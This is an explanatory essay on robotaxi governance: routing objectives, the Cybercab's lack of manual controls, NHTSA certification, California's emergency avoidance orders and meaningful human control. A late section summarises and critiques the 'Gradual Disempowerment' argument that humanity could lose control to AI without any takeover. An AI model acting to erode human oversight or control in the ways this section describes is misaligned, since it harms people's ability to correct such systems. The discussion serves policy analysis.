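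This too is only a model, and it assumes that other drivers don't change their routes in response to the robotaxis and that each robotaxi detects every vehicle on its stretch of road. At a 10% share, the software took about 160 seconds on average to calculate new routes, which it was supposed to do every 100 seconds, so the method isn't yet fast enough for a fleet that size.

### What operators say they minimise

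There is little public evidence of which of these aims, if any, guides a real fleet. Waymo compares its planning to typing a destination into a navigation app, and says its cars plan from detailed maps and adjust to what happens on the road. But neither this description nor the list of conditions it gives passengers specifies an objective. A passenger can't learn from them whether the software would delay her by three minutes so that the car finished nearer its next customer.

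In a post about its driverless service in Phoenix, Waymo (2021) named routing among the subjects riders commonly asked about and said that its team reviewed their feedback on the route.

The fixed fare is indirect evidence about Waymo's routing. Waymo earns nothing extra from a detour, so it normally has a reason to get passengers to their destinations quickly. That incentive would weaken if someone paid for the data collected on the way, or if the detour kept the car near a place where bookings were about to rise.

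Brown and Das offer only limited evidence that automated vehicles often choose the route that suits the individual vehicle. If this is right, today's robotaxis belong in the first row of the table with half the cars driven by people. They would neither ease congestion for anyone else nor sacrifice their own passengers' time.

A passenger can compare the route on the car's screen with one from a navigation app on her phone. If the app shows a route that is four minutes faster, the operator may have chosen the car's route for some reason other than her arrival time. The car could be avoiding a road the operator doesn't yet trust its cars on or a closure the app has missed, or it could be helping to ease congestion or survey traffic, but she can't tell which from the route on the screen.

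### Enforcing the better plan, or any other

People who favour central routing can cite the 26 minutes. Drivers in the two-road example all want a shorter trip, but their freedom to switch roads prevents it. Asking them to hold back wouldn't work for long, because each would gain by breaking the agreement. A fleet whose passengers can't change roads doesn't depend on their restraint, and if passengers were rotated fairly between the roads, all of them would be better off than if they had all chosen for themselves.

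Passengers would have just as little choice if the operator used the coin toss or sent them through the town's traffic jams. Neither would require the software to have a different kind of power. In Wang and Feng's simulation, the only setting that differs between the quick trips and the slow ones is the weight on data, a number that an engineer can change for the whole fleet and that no passenger sees. Competition would restrain an operator that made trips much longer, but passengers are unlikely to notice an extra minute or two. An extra minute on each of half a million weekly trips adds up to over 8,000 hours a week.

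Central routing is therefore easier to defend when someone outside the company can check its objective. A regulator could require an operator to state that objective, compare a sample of completed trips with the fastest routes available at the time, and ask the operator to explain any consistent differences. Jamróz and colleagues, who want policymakers to consider regulating the market, point to methods for detecting coordinated routing from outside the company. These could help if the operator's account was incomplete.

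Some detours could also be voluntary. If an operator offered a passenger two dollars off to take a longer route and record the traffic, she would know why the trip would take longer and could decline if she was late for work.

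## Cars built without a steering wheel

When Waymos stalled in San Francisco, firefighters moved one that was blocking the way to a burning substation. That car still had a steering wheel. The trade publication article *Tesla’s Cybercab is live in Austin*, from MarketScale, points out that a firefighter, tow operator or technician can often steer and brake a conventional car even after its automation has failed. The passenger has handed over the driving, but the fleet operator can still let someone at the scene take over.

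A car without a steering wheel and pedals is much harder to move. It moves if its software drives it or someone sends it commands. Otherwise, people have to push it or tow it away.

### The Cybercab, the Zoox vehicle and the Ojai

Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla opened public rides in Austin on 3 September 2026 and in Dallas in November, according to Asianet Newsable. Its other robotaxis are Model Ys, which have the usual controls.

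Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, and its remote assistants can only advise it. If its software can't follow their advice and it gets stuck, someone presumably has to go to the vehicle.

Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, has a removable steering wheel and pedals, Asianet Newsable reported. A technician could presumably drive it like any other car once these are fitted. That helps at a blocked junction only if the wheel is in the car or the technician has brought it.

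A few Cybercabs also have a steering wheel and pedals, for testing. According to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), these cars have a different driver's airbag and extra wiring and structures to support the steering column. Converting an ordinary Cybercab would mean rebuilding part of the cabin, so Waymo can change its mind about an Ojai far more cheaply than Tesla can about a Cybercab.

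### Reasons for removing the controls

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the Cybercab as a clean-slate design optimised for autonomy, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab production starts Q2 2026, Elon Musk confirms*. At $29,990 it is the cheapest car Tesla has ever sold. Leaving out the controls and having only two seats must both reduce the cost, but the price doesn't show how much each contributes.

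Removing the wheel also frees some space. A child seat doesn't fit on the driver's side of the test version, which has a wheel, whereas the two seats in an ordinary Cybercab are equivalent. Parents can't use this space yet because Tesla doesn't allow children under 13 in the Cybercabs it runs as robotaxis.

Tesla has also argued that the Cybercab could make travel easier for people whose disabilities prevent them from driving, according to Daily Sabah's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers' for $29,990*. This is a good argument for a car that drives itself, but not for removing the steering wheel, because a blind passenger can ride in the back of a Waymo without the wheel getting in her way.

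Preventing misuse is a stronger reason to leave out the steering wheel. Waymo has to forbid passengers to touch the wheel and rely on them to obey, whereas a drunk passenger in a Cybercab has no wheel to grab. But leaving it out also prevents a firefighter from steering the car when there is a good reason to move it.

### Moving a stopped Cybercab

It is fairly easy to keep a Cybercab from moving. According to Tesla, the car is designed to park and disengage if someone leaves a door open or a passenger's seat belt comes undone. Emergency crews can also chock the wheels and "cage" the car by placing obstacles all round it where its cameras can see them. Tesla still tells crews to wait for its staff to confirm that the car won't drive off.

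Getting a Cybercab to move usually requires Tesla's help. A firefighter calls the company's support line or speaks to its staff through the car's outside speakers. He must be in uniform and show a badge to a camera on the pillar behind the door. A Tesla representative checks his identity and unlocks the onboard controls. SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab* quotes this procedure from Tesla's plan for emergency crews.

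These controls are on the touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes videos posted by two riders, Matthew Skrzypczak and David Moss, who came across the controls in September. The screen showed a joystick apparently meant to move the car forwards, backwards and to either side, with buttons for sounding the horn and stopping the car. Neither man could make the car move, so the lock seems to have worked even though the screen shouldn't have appeared.

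| How the car moves | Who moves it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Tesla's staff | A connection and a car that can still drive |
| On-screen joystick | A firefighter or police officer | Tesla's permission and a working touchscreen |
| Pushing | A firefighter or police officer, with Tesla's help | Low-voltage power, neutral gear and a speed of 5 mph or less |
| Towing | A tow operator | Tesla's confirmation that the car is immobilised, and all four tyres off the ground |

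The last requirement exists because the motor can generate electricity and may overheat when the wheels turn. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* says that people pushing the car steer it by turning the front tyres by hand. Tesla's June guide gives that instruction as part of the towing procedure, to help line the car up with the truck, but someone pushing a Cybercab round a corner may well have to do the same.

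Matthew McElearney, a fire captain in Austin, told NBC News that the Cybercab's touchscreen might not work if a firefighter had gloves on or dirty hands, or if the screen was cracked or had no power (Jalopnik, *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*). Jalopnik added that there had been no reports of a Cybercab obstructing an emergency. Wilkins (2026), in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*, reported that firefighters in Texas want federal regulators to require a steering wheel.

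The captain's concern about power applies especially after a crash. Tesla warns that a collision may cut the low-voltage supply, which runs the touchscreen, and advises against reconnecting it. Crews may also cut the supply themselves to make the car safe to work on, which disconnects the outside speakers they may be using to talk to Tesla. The parking brake also comes on when the supply fails. If a damaged Cybercab is blocking a fire engine, the crew may therefore have to choose between moving the car quickly and making it safe.

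The missing wheel only partly explains why these cars are hard to move. An ordinary electric car can also be hard to move when its low-voltage battery is dead. But if the battery works and only the automation has failed, a person can still drive a car that has a wheel.

A lost connection might be the hardest case. Under Tesla's plan, a Cybercab with connection or hardware trouble tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, according to The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*. That would be better than what the cars in Wuhan did. But if the car can't reach a safe place, Tesla's staff may not be able to see a badge held up to its camera. Staff may also be busy, and a crew that needs them to unlock a joystick could wait a long time, as San Francisco's dispatchers did on Waymo's hotline.

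### Federal standards that assume a driver

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. They don't need prior approval from the regulator, NHTSA, but it can investigate afterwards.

Many of the standards assume that a person is driving, including those for brake pedals, mirrors and windscreen wipers. NHTSA is rewriting several of them, and in June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving. It says the existing standards stay in force until the rewriting is finished.

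In the meantime, a manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption. The agency may let it deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year that don't meet the standards, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?*, which relays a Reuters report.

Zoox first certified its vehicle itself, and NHTSA began a review in 2022. The agency closed the case in 2025 and granted Zoox a temporary exemption, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026). The exemption was for demonstrations, although ABC News describes it as permission for commercial service. Zoox got approval for a limited commercial service only in July 2026.

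Tesla has no exemption and instead certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 3 September, the day of the Austin launch, according to Electrek, and announced it the next day. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 cars, although Tesla had listed only 45 Cybercabs with the Texas authorities by then, as Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026) reported.

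NHTSA is investigating Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, not a crash. The agency wants to know what process and technical data Tesla relied on, and whether the company decided that some standards don't apply to the car.

The Cybercab breaks the brake pedal rule if the rule means that every car must have a pedal, but it might comply if the rule means only that a human driver must be able to brake with her foot. Tesla hasn't published its reasoning, but its head of engineering, Lars Moravy, has said that the limit of 2,500 wouldn't apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks no reasonable interpretation would let the car comply. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* relays both views from Reuters.

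NHTSA's proposal is some evidence for Brooks's position, since an agency has little need to drop a requirement for cars that aren't subject to it. But agencies also rewrite rules to remove doubt, so the proposal isn't conclusive.

A week after opening the investigation, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions under oath. Tesla replied on 30 October and asked the agency to keep the whole file confidential. By mid-November NHTSA had announced no findings.

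Texas doesn't approve individual vehicle models. Companies attest to the state that their vehicles meet federal standards, so Texas relies on the same certification that NHTSA is questioning.

The limit would matter a great deal to Tesla, which plans to build a million Cybercabs in Germany, according to a Reuters report cited by Asianet Newsable. The company and the Trump administration both want to remove barriers to driverless cars, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), but they may disagree about how fast. New rules could settle the dispute before the investigation does. If NHTSA instead insisted on a brake pedal, Tesla couldn't add one with a software update, which is how Waymo made its fixes for school buses and construction zones.

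### Owning a car that you cannot drive

On 13 November 2026, Tesla announced that it was inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use. The car costs $29,990 before tax, including a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit. A compulsory subscription costs $299 a month after the first month. Deliveries were due to start in Austin in December.

Potter calculates in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that this comes to about $65,600 over ten years if prices don't change. That is roughly $18 a day before charging and insurance. If a robotaxi ride cost $9, the owner would have to use the car in place of two rides a day to break even. Musk has called the subscription too expensive and expects it to fall towards $115.

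*Tesla Cybercab now on sale for personal use in the US* (2026), on the Malaysian motoring site paultan.org, gives the fullest account of the terms. The subscription includes automated driving, remote support, roadside assistance and scheduled servicing, for which the car can drive itself to and from the workshop. The owner pays for insurance, parking and charging, and can charge the car only at fast-charging stations.

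In return she gets a car that nobody else uses. Unlike a Waymo, it can wait for her while she runs an errand. That may matter a lot to someone who can't drive.

But Tesla still decides where the car can go. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI software, said owners' cars would work in all the same areas as the robotaxis. Under the subscription agreement, however, the two areas may differ, and Tesla may shrink the owner's area or restrict the car by type of road or weather. It can also locate the car, restrict it or take control of it remotely. After three "strikeouts" for improper or unsafe use, Tesla can suspend the car for a week without reducing the monthly payment.

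The owner has few ways out of this arrangement:

- She may not use the car for deliveries, rentals or paid rides without Tesla's approval.
- Only Tesla or a provider it authorises may tint the windows, wrap the body or change the wheels.
- She may not sell the car or give it away without Tesla's written permission. If she does, she owes at least $50,000, or the full value of the deal if that is higher, and Tesla can disable the car.
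- Tesla may buy the car back whenever it likes, at a market value that it determines.

Tesla presumably wants to stop people reselling scarce early cars at a profit or running their own taxi firms with them. That could justify a ban for the first year or so, but it doesn't explain why Tesla needs the right to buy the car back at any time.

A Cybercab's owner can cancel the subscription at any time, but the car "will not operate without an active Autonomy Subscription". A Model Y owner who stops paying for automated features can still drive the car. The Cybercab has manual controls that move it at up to 2 miles an hour, but Tesla doesn't intend them for public roads and requires the user to have an American driving licence. People who can't drive, whom Tesla says the car could help most, therefore couldn't use these controls even to move it across a car park.

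The same problem could arise while she is still paying. If Tesla removed her street from the service area, she couldn't drive the car out or sell it without permission. Tesla would have the right to buy the car back, but the reported terms don't require it to.

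## California's rules for ordering a fleet out of an area

Tesla can shrink the area where a Cybercab drives, even if the car's owner lives in the part Tesla removes. Since 1 July 2026, California's emergency services have also been able to temporarily keep robotaxi fleets out of an area. A dispatcher can send a company the location of a fire, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area or stay away.

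The power to order a fleet out of an area comes from Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, which the California DMV then had to turn into detailed rules. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department published a draft in April 2025 and revised it twice after public comment. The comment period on the first revision ended on 18 December 2025, two days before the San Francisco power cut that left Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights. The department adopted the rules on 28 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, some took effect immediately, but the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

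The California DMV's press release announcing the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is a fair guide to the main points, but the adopted text is narrower in several places.

| Subject | Press release | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for an order | "A public safety issue" | A sudden, unexpected emergency |
| Cars already in the area | Must exit | The company must direct them to leave |
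| How long an order lasts | The duration of the incident | The time the official specifies, including any extension |
| Manual override | First responders get access | They get access if the car has an override system |
| Traffic violations | Police can "cite" companies | Police can issue a notice, which carries no fine |
| Limits on a permit | Fleet size, location, speed and weather | Fleet size, location, road type, weather, hours and staff on board, among others |

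### Sending an order

The California DMV lets any "emergency response official" order robotaxis to stay off a street, such as one where a block of flats is on fire. The term includes dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews, but isn't limited to them. The definition doesn't require a particular rank or a supervisor's approval, so a firefighter could send the order herself, though she would more likely radio a dispatcher.

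Before the fire department can send orders, it must tell each company that it wants to begin, and the company then has 30 business days to explain how. A department that first asked on 1 July might have had to wait until the middle of August, too late for the Fourth of July fireworks unless companies responded faster than the rules require.

The message can be sent by any commonly available method, presumably including phone or email. It has to identify a location by street address, junction, map coordinates or any other customary description. The definition doesn't give a radius around an address, so unless the dispatcher describes the boundary, the company has to guess whether "leave 200 Grant Avenue" means leaving one block or six.

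The order must also respond to an emergency, which the rules define as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A fireworks display or a parade wouldn't qualify on its own, because the city knows about it weeks ahead, but a fire or a crowd crush at the event would. Companies can still keep their own cars off roads for planned events, as Waymo did because of a protest.

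Once the company receives the message, the location becomes an "avoidance area" and the two minutes begin.

### Telling cars to leave and getting them out

Under the stricter first draft, described in the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, driverless cars could not operate in an avoidance area until the agency that had sent the order allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went further than Assembly Bill 1777, and the department agreed. Under the adopted text, the company has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid" the area, but there is no deadline for the cars to leave.

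During San Francisco's power cut, the city asked robotaxi companies at 5.32 p.m. to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue. The new rules would have given Waymo two minutes, until 5.34, to send its instruction. Waymo would have complied by sending it in time, even if its car was still in the fire crew's way 20 minutes later.

The instruction might not have moved that car anyway. If the car was waiting at a dark junction for an assistant's answer, an order to leave wouldn't have provided that answer. An order would have helped more by keeping other cars from joining the queue. In Wuhan, the cars had probably lost their connection, so even an instruction sent within seconds might never have reached them.

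There is a good case for the softer duty, because a company controls when it sends an instruction but not how quickly a street clears, and a car hemmed in by fire engines can't drive away. A strict deadline for leaving the area might also encourage companies to make their cars squeeze past hoses and people on foot. But a rule that measures only when the company sent the instruction gives it little reason to improve how its cars respond. The department could have kept the two-minute deadline and also required companies to report when the last car left.

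The adopted text handles the end of an order better than the draft did. The official gives a duration and can extend it, and the order expires on its own even if she forgets about it after the fire is out. Under the draft, the street would have stayed closed to robotaxis until somebody remembered to reopen it. The adopted text has no procedure for ending an order early, though. If she asks for six hours and the crew leaves after one, a second message would presumably be enough, but under the rules the area "shall remain in place" for the time she first gave.

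The California DMV, not the fire department, can punish a company that ignores the department's order. It can suspend, revoke or restrict a deployment permit when a company breaks the rules, normally after 30 days' written notice. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, so it could step in if a company sent its instruction on time but its cars were dangerously slow to leave. The rules set no fine. Restricting a permit seems harsh for one late message but about right for a company that is repeatedly late.

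### Reaching the company in 30 seconds

The order covers an area, but an emergency crew often needs to move one particular car. Companies must now keep a dedicated phone line open whenever their cars are on public roads, with enough staff to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link that lets an official beside it reach the company just as fast. In both cases, the person who answers must have "situational awareness". The rules don't define this term, but it ought to include being able to tell where the car is.

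An answer within thirty seconds would have been a large improvement on the evening of the power cut, when the city's dispatchers spent most of their calls to Waymo on hold. Their 31 calls totalled a little over two and a half hours in a five-hour period, so on average about half a call was in progress at any moment. A handful of people could probably have answered them all promptly, even allowing for bunching and for calls from crews in the street. It is harder to ensure that whoever answers can do something about the car.

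The rules don't make clear whether a company must be able to move a car when an official orders it to. They require remote staff able to "immobilize" the car, let an official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. A company might read the "or" to mean that any one of the three is enough, but immobilizing a car doesn't help if it is already blocking a fire engine. Making a car move on command is also hard to reconcile with remote assistance as most companies describe it, because the software may reject a person's suggestion. The rules set no deadline for moving the car once someone has answered the call.

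A manual override would avoid the phone call, but the rules don't require one. If a car has one, the override must let police and firefighters stop or move the car in an emergency, and the company must train them to use it. This requirement doesn't cover ambulance crews, although they may order a whole fleet out of an area. Each company must also publish a plan for first responders and review it at least once a year. The plan must explain how crews can get a car out of traffic, by themselves or with the company's help.

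Inside Global Tech, which publishes legal commentary, suggests that federal law might override these equipment rules, because requirements such as the voice link could intrude on vehicle design, which NHTSA regulates. It discusses emergency orders separately, as rules of the road. States have long made such rules, so the orders are probably less open to challenge.

Driverless lorries, which the same rules allow in California for the first time, are largely outside this system because the two-minute duty covers only vehicles with a weight rating below 10,001 pounds. Companies with heavier vehicles must answer the phone within 30 seconds, and their remote staff must follow first responders' directions at a detour, but an official can't use an emergency order to clear all their lorries from a district. The rules also leave unclear whether a company's "fleet" includes cars it has sold to private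 owners.

### Police notices and limits on permits

When a driverless car runs a red light, there is no driver for the police to fine. Since 1 July, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company. The notice lists the alleged violation, time, place and number plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. If the officer has stopped the car, they leave the notice with the registration and insurance papers or hand it to a company employee who comes to the scene.

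The company must forward the notice to the California DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer thought the car's driving was dangerous and asked for a priority review. Officers have to send the department a copy only when they issue a notice without stopping the car, so after a traffic stop the department relies on the company to report itself.

A notice carries no fine, but a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company of Waymo's size. Unlike an ordinary ticket, which concerns one driver, a notice is evidence about software that the whole fleet shares. Several notices for the same mistake could lead the department to demand video and sensor data, and then to restrict the permit. An officer must witness a violation to issue a notice, but the department can also question a company about credible reports from the public, including online posts.

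The California DMV can restrict a company's permit to deal with a problem without closing the service. It can limit the types of road the cars use, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to MyNewsLA. It can also require a person on board or cut the number of cars in a district, which might suit a company whose remote assistants can't keep up. If cars are under an open federal recall of their driving software, the DMV can suspend them immediately. In each case the company gets its permission back by showing that it has dealt with the fault.

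### Measuring how fast the cars leave

Judging the emergency orders would require knowing how many were issued and how long each fleet took to leave. The rules don't require companies to report either figure, or the department to publish the number of police notices. The state's two-minute and 30-second requirements therefore don't show how companies have performed since July.

Companies must report "immobilizations". The California DMV counts a stop as an immobilization only if the car can't continue driving and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, at the scene or remotely. Each report must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, whether it interfered at an emergency scene, and whether another of the company's cars was stuck within 50 metres.

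Under this definition, Waymo would have had to report at most 63 of its 1,593 long stops during the power cut. A car that held up an ambulance for 20 minutes and then left unaided wouldn't appear in the reports.

### Supervisors in Germany, licensed operators in Britain

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, gives much of the responsibility to an individual. A driverless vehicle must have a technical supervisor, who can work remotely but must be able to switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle may drive only in an area the authorities have approved. The supervisor's work resembles that of a Californian remote assistant, but German law defines the role by what one person must be able to do for a vehicle, rather than by how quickly a company must answer calls.

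Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the licensed operator, responsible for overseeing any journey a vehicle makes with nobody on board in charge of it. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the system fully working in the second half of 2027.

Both approaches decide in advance who looks after a vehicle. California's emergency order is for sudden changes in conditions, such as smoke filling a street that was safe a few hours earlier, and it lets someone outside the company change the routes.

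### Who checks the order

Police and firefighters could always close a street, but they needed people or barriers to do it, and drivers usually found out when they arrived. A message to a robotaxi company can reroute hundreds of cars before any of them reaches the closure. An order covering a few blocks can also be less disruptive than taking every car off the streets, as San Francisco's mayor asked Waymo to do during the power cut, because it would not affect most passengers' trips.

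A passenger whose trip does cross those blocks has no say, and the rules don't require the company to warn her or get her to her destination. Suppose she is going to collect her elderly father from the building next to the fire. In a taxi, she could explain this to the officer at the cordon, who might let her through or send someone to fetch him. The robotaxi will turn away several streets earlier, and a support agent can't lift the order. She can still get out and walk to the cordon, if she realises in time why the car has turned.

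The main protections against a bad order are the definition of an emergency, the list of people who may send an order and the requirement that they state how long it will last. The rules don't limit the size of the area or the length of the order. They don't say how a company should confirm who sent an order, and they give the company no right to refuse one it doubts. Nobody has to record the reason for an order or review the decision afterwards.

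The most likely problem is an honest mistake. If a dispatcher enters a latitude with the second decimal place off by one, the area moves by about 1.1 kilometres. Robotaxis would leave a quiet neighbourhood while others continued towards the fire. The fire crew would probably notice cars still arriving, but nobody in the neighbourhood would know where to report that the robotaxis had left.

Someone could also impersonate a dispatcher to order a fleet out of an area. Companies must certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting hackers and "false vehicle control commands", but a convincing impostor wouldn't need to hack a car because the company would send the command itself. Two minutes is enough time to check a password, but it may not be enough to call a busy fire station and get an answer.

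Deliberate misuse by officials would be harder to detect. Robotaxis film their surroundings, so an officer who didn't want an arrest recorded could report an emergency and have the cars sent away. The definition forbids this, but without a record of why the order was sent, anyone reviewing a complaint would have only the officer's account to rely on. By contrast, when the department restricts a company's permit immediately, the company can have a hearing within 21 days of asking for one.

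A hearing would be pointless for an order that ends in two hours, but the dispatcher's system could log the sender's name, the reason, and when the order began and ended without delaying anyone. The company could add when its last car left. The two sides could also agree on a password during the 30 business days they already have to set up the channel.

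## Whether the passenger has lost control that matters

A passenger on her way to collect her father can't persuade a robotaxi to drive up to the cordon, but she couldn't have persuaded a bus to leave its route either. Robotaxi passengers haven't lost control over steering or braking, because taxi, bus and train passengers never had it. But when it comes to routes, taxi and train passengers each had something that robotaxi passengers lack.

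### What taxi and train passengers had

The woman who knew about the roadworks could influence her taxi driver but not control him. He could ignore her, but he could also understand a reason nobody had planned for, such as a father in danger. An operator could restore much of this influence with a short menu of routes and a button for avoiding a road. Unplanned reasons are harder to accommodate, because a menu covers only the requests its designers thought of.

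A taxi driver can also break a rule in an emergency. If his passenger has chest pains, he can use a bus lane and stop in the ambulance bay. In a robotaxi, she can change the destination to the hospital and call support, but the car will presumably drive there much as it would on any other trip. She has lost a driver who can make exceptions for her, though not all such exceptions are worth keeping. A driver who will run a red light for a sick passenger may also run one for a late passenger, and late passengers are far more common.

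Taxi drivers decide separately, so they rarely all make the same mistake at once. Railways never had this protection, since a signal failure can stop every train on a line, but a stopped train stays on its own track. A stopped robotaxi may block a fire engine. Losing the protection of separate drivers therefore mostly harms people outside the car, and giving the passenger a button would not make up for that harm.

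A train passenger has less influence over her trip than a robotaxi passenger, because she can't change the destination or ask to get out between stations. But she knows the route before she boards, everyone on the train takes the same one, and if the railway closes a station, all the people who used it can object to the same public decision. Robotaxi software picks a route for each trip separately, so two neighbours going to the same place may get different roads, and neither can find out why. An operator could fix this too by publishing what its software minimises.

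### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but they did not agree on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition and suggested that it could also apply to self-driving cars.

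Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process by which she decided responds to reasons and is her own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons. Someone terrified of open spaces may see an injured stranger in the street, know that she ought to help, and still be unable to go out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the process by which people decide, and they arrive at two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

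Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so it would have behaved differently if either had been different. A system can give the right answer without tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was only checking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training data were standing in it. The Waymos that entered closed freeway lanes in May 2026 may have made a similar mistake, if their software treated an empty lane as a safe one.

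Tracing requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect others. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible. She may be responsible for something she did long before the harm, just as we blame a drunk driver for his earlier decision to drink.

Both conditions can be met without anyone holding a steering wheel. Having a human in the loop is not enough to meet them, because that person may lack the information or options to judge well. The assistant who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was in the loop, but the car still drove past the children.

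Changing one detail at a time in the woman's robotaxi trip along the ring road shows what the conditions demand. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, it brakes. If the highway patrol closes the ring road, the operator sends the car another way. But if her train leaves in 15 minutes instead of an hour, and she knows about the queue, the car still takes the ring road. The car therefore tracks the reasons of lawmakers and the operator but not hers.

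Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept that, because they allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers, programmers or legislators. They say an automated car should follow society's traffic rules, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them. A wish to avoid a queue is hardly a moral reason anyway, but a father being in danger is. A robotaxi that can't take that danger into account has a gap in its tracking of moral reasons, unless someone on the support line can act on it.

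Tracing is harder to check from outside. Somebody at the operator presumably understands the routing software but may not feel answerable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can happen with weapons. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Similarly, an engineer at a robotaxi company might know that closure data can be a day old but think the operations team is responsible for the trips, while the operations team accepts responsibility but believes the data is current. No one person would then have all the necessary understanding, even though the company as a whole would.

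*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) criticises the account as ambiguous, because "reasons" can mean the reasons people act on or the reasons they ought to act on, and tries to repair it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war, and they count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what she wants. By that standard, an operator that gave its most patient passengers the slow road every day would also pass if an executive had understood and chosen the policy.

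They reply in their paper that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. A system under such control can pursue bad goals, but the control guarantees that someone is responsible for them. This is a fair answer to a philosopher worried about blame, but it does little for the passenger on the slow road, who would like to help choose the route, not just know who chose it.

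### Companies that no longer need drivers

Passengers may also have had influence because taxi firms couldn't operate without people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but much broader argument, that humanity could lose control of its future through a series of changes that each look useful, without any AI system seizing power.

Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems also serve people because they can't function without human work and thought. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices has to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, this dependence weakens, and voting and consumer choice may weaken with it. Losses in one area also speed up losses in another, because economic power shapes politics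 and culture, which shape the economy in turn. People might eventually be unable to recover their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss robotaxis. They mention transport only in passing, when they refer to a coffee supply chain and logistics algorithms, so applying their argument to fleets means extending it.

The extension is most convincing for the drivers. UPS drivers could win limits on the use of tracking data because the company needed them to turn up for work, and driverless vans would remove that leverage. Drivers could also refuse to take part in something they thought wrong. An official who wanted to stop taxis from dropping people near a demonstration would once have needed thousands of drivers to cooperate, but with robotaxis would need only a handful of companies. California's definition of an emergency forbids using the new orders this way, but the drivers' ability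 to refuse was a safeguard that didn't depend on the wording of a regulation.

It works less well for passengers. Robotaxi companies still need passengers to pay the fares. The old dependence on drivers never served passengers reliably, because some drivers overcharged strangers or turned away people with guide dogs. Several passengers Deng and He interviewed in China preferred robotaxis for such reasons.

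*Gradual Disempowerment* has also been criticised as a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and a similar scenario, pointing out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. The rollout of robotaxis has been interrupted many times. China stopped issuing permits after the failure in Wuhan, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways within a week of the incident near Burlingame. In both places, public authorities used their ordinary powers and the companies complied.

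But the authorities could do this with little disruption, because most people in those cities had other ways to travel. If a single fleet carried four-fifths of a city's commuters, suspending it would keep nurses from hospitals and children from school, so a regulator would hesitate. The disagreement is therefore about whether explicit controls stay usable as dependence grows. No robotaxi fleet is big enough yet to test that, and the argument still rests on reasoning without a measured result. *Position* (2025), a position paper by Kulveit and colleagues at the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a version of it.

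### Fewer crashes

Operators have a more practical answer to complaints about control. They argue that their cars crash less often than human drivers do, and there is good evidence for this in Waymo's case.

Some of the evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers, writing in a peer-reviewed journal. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found that over 7.1 million miles with no human driver, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers, and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. When they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

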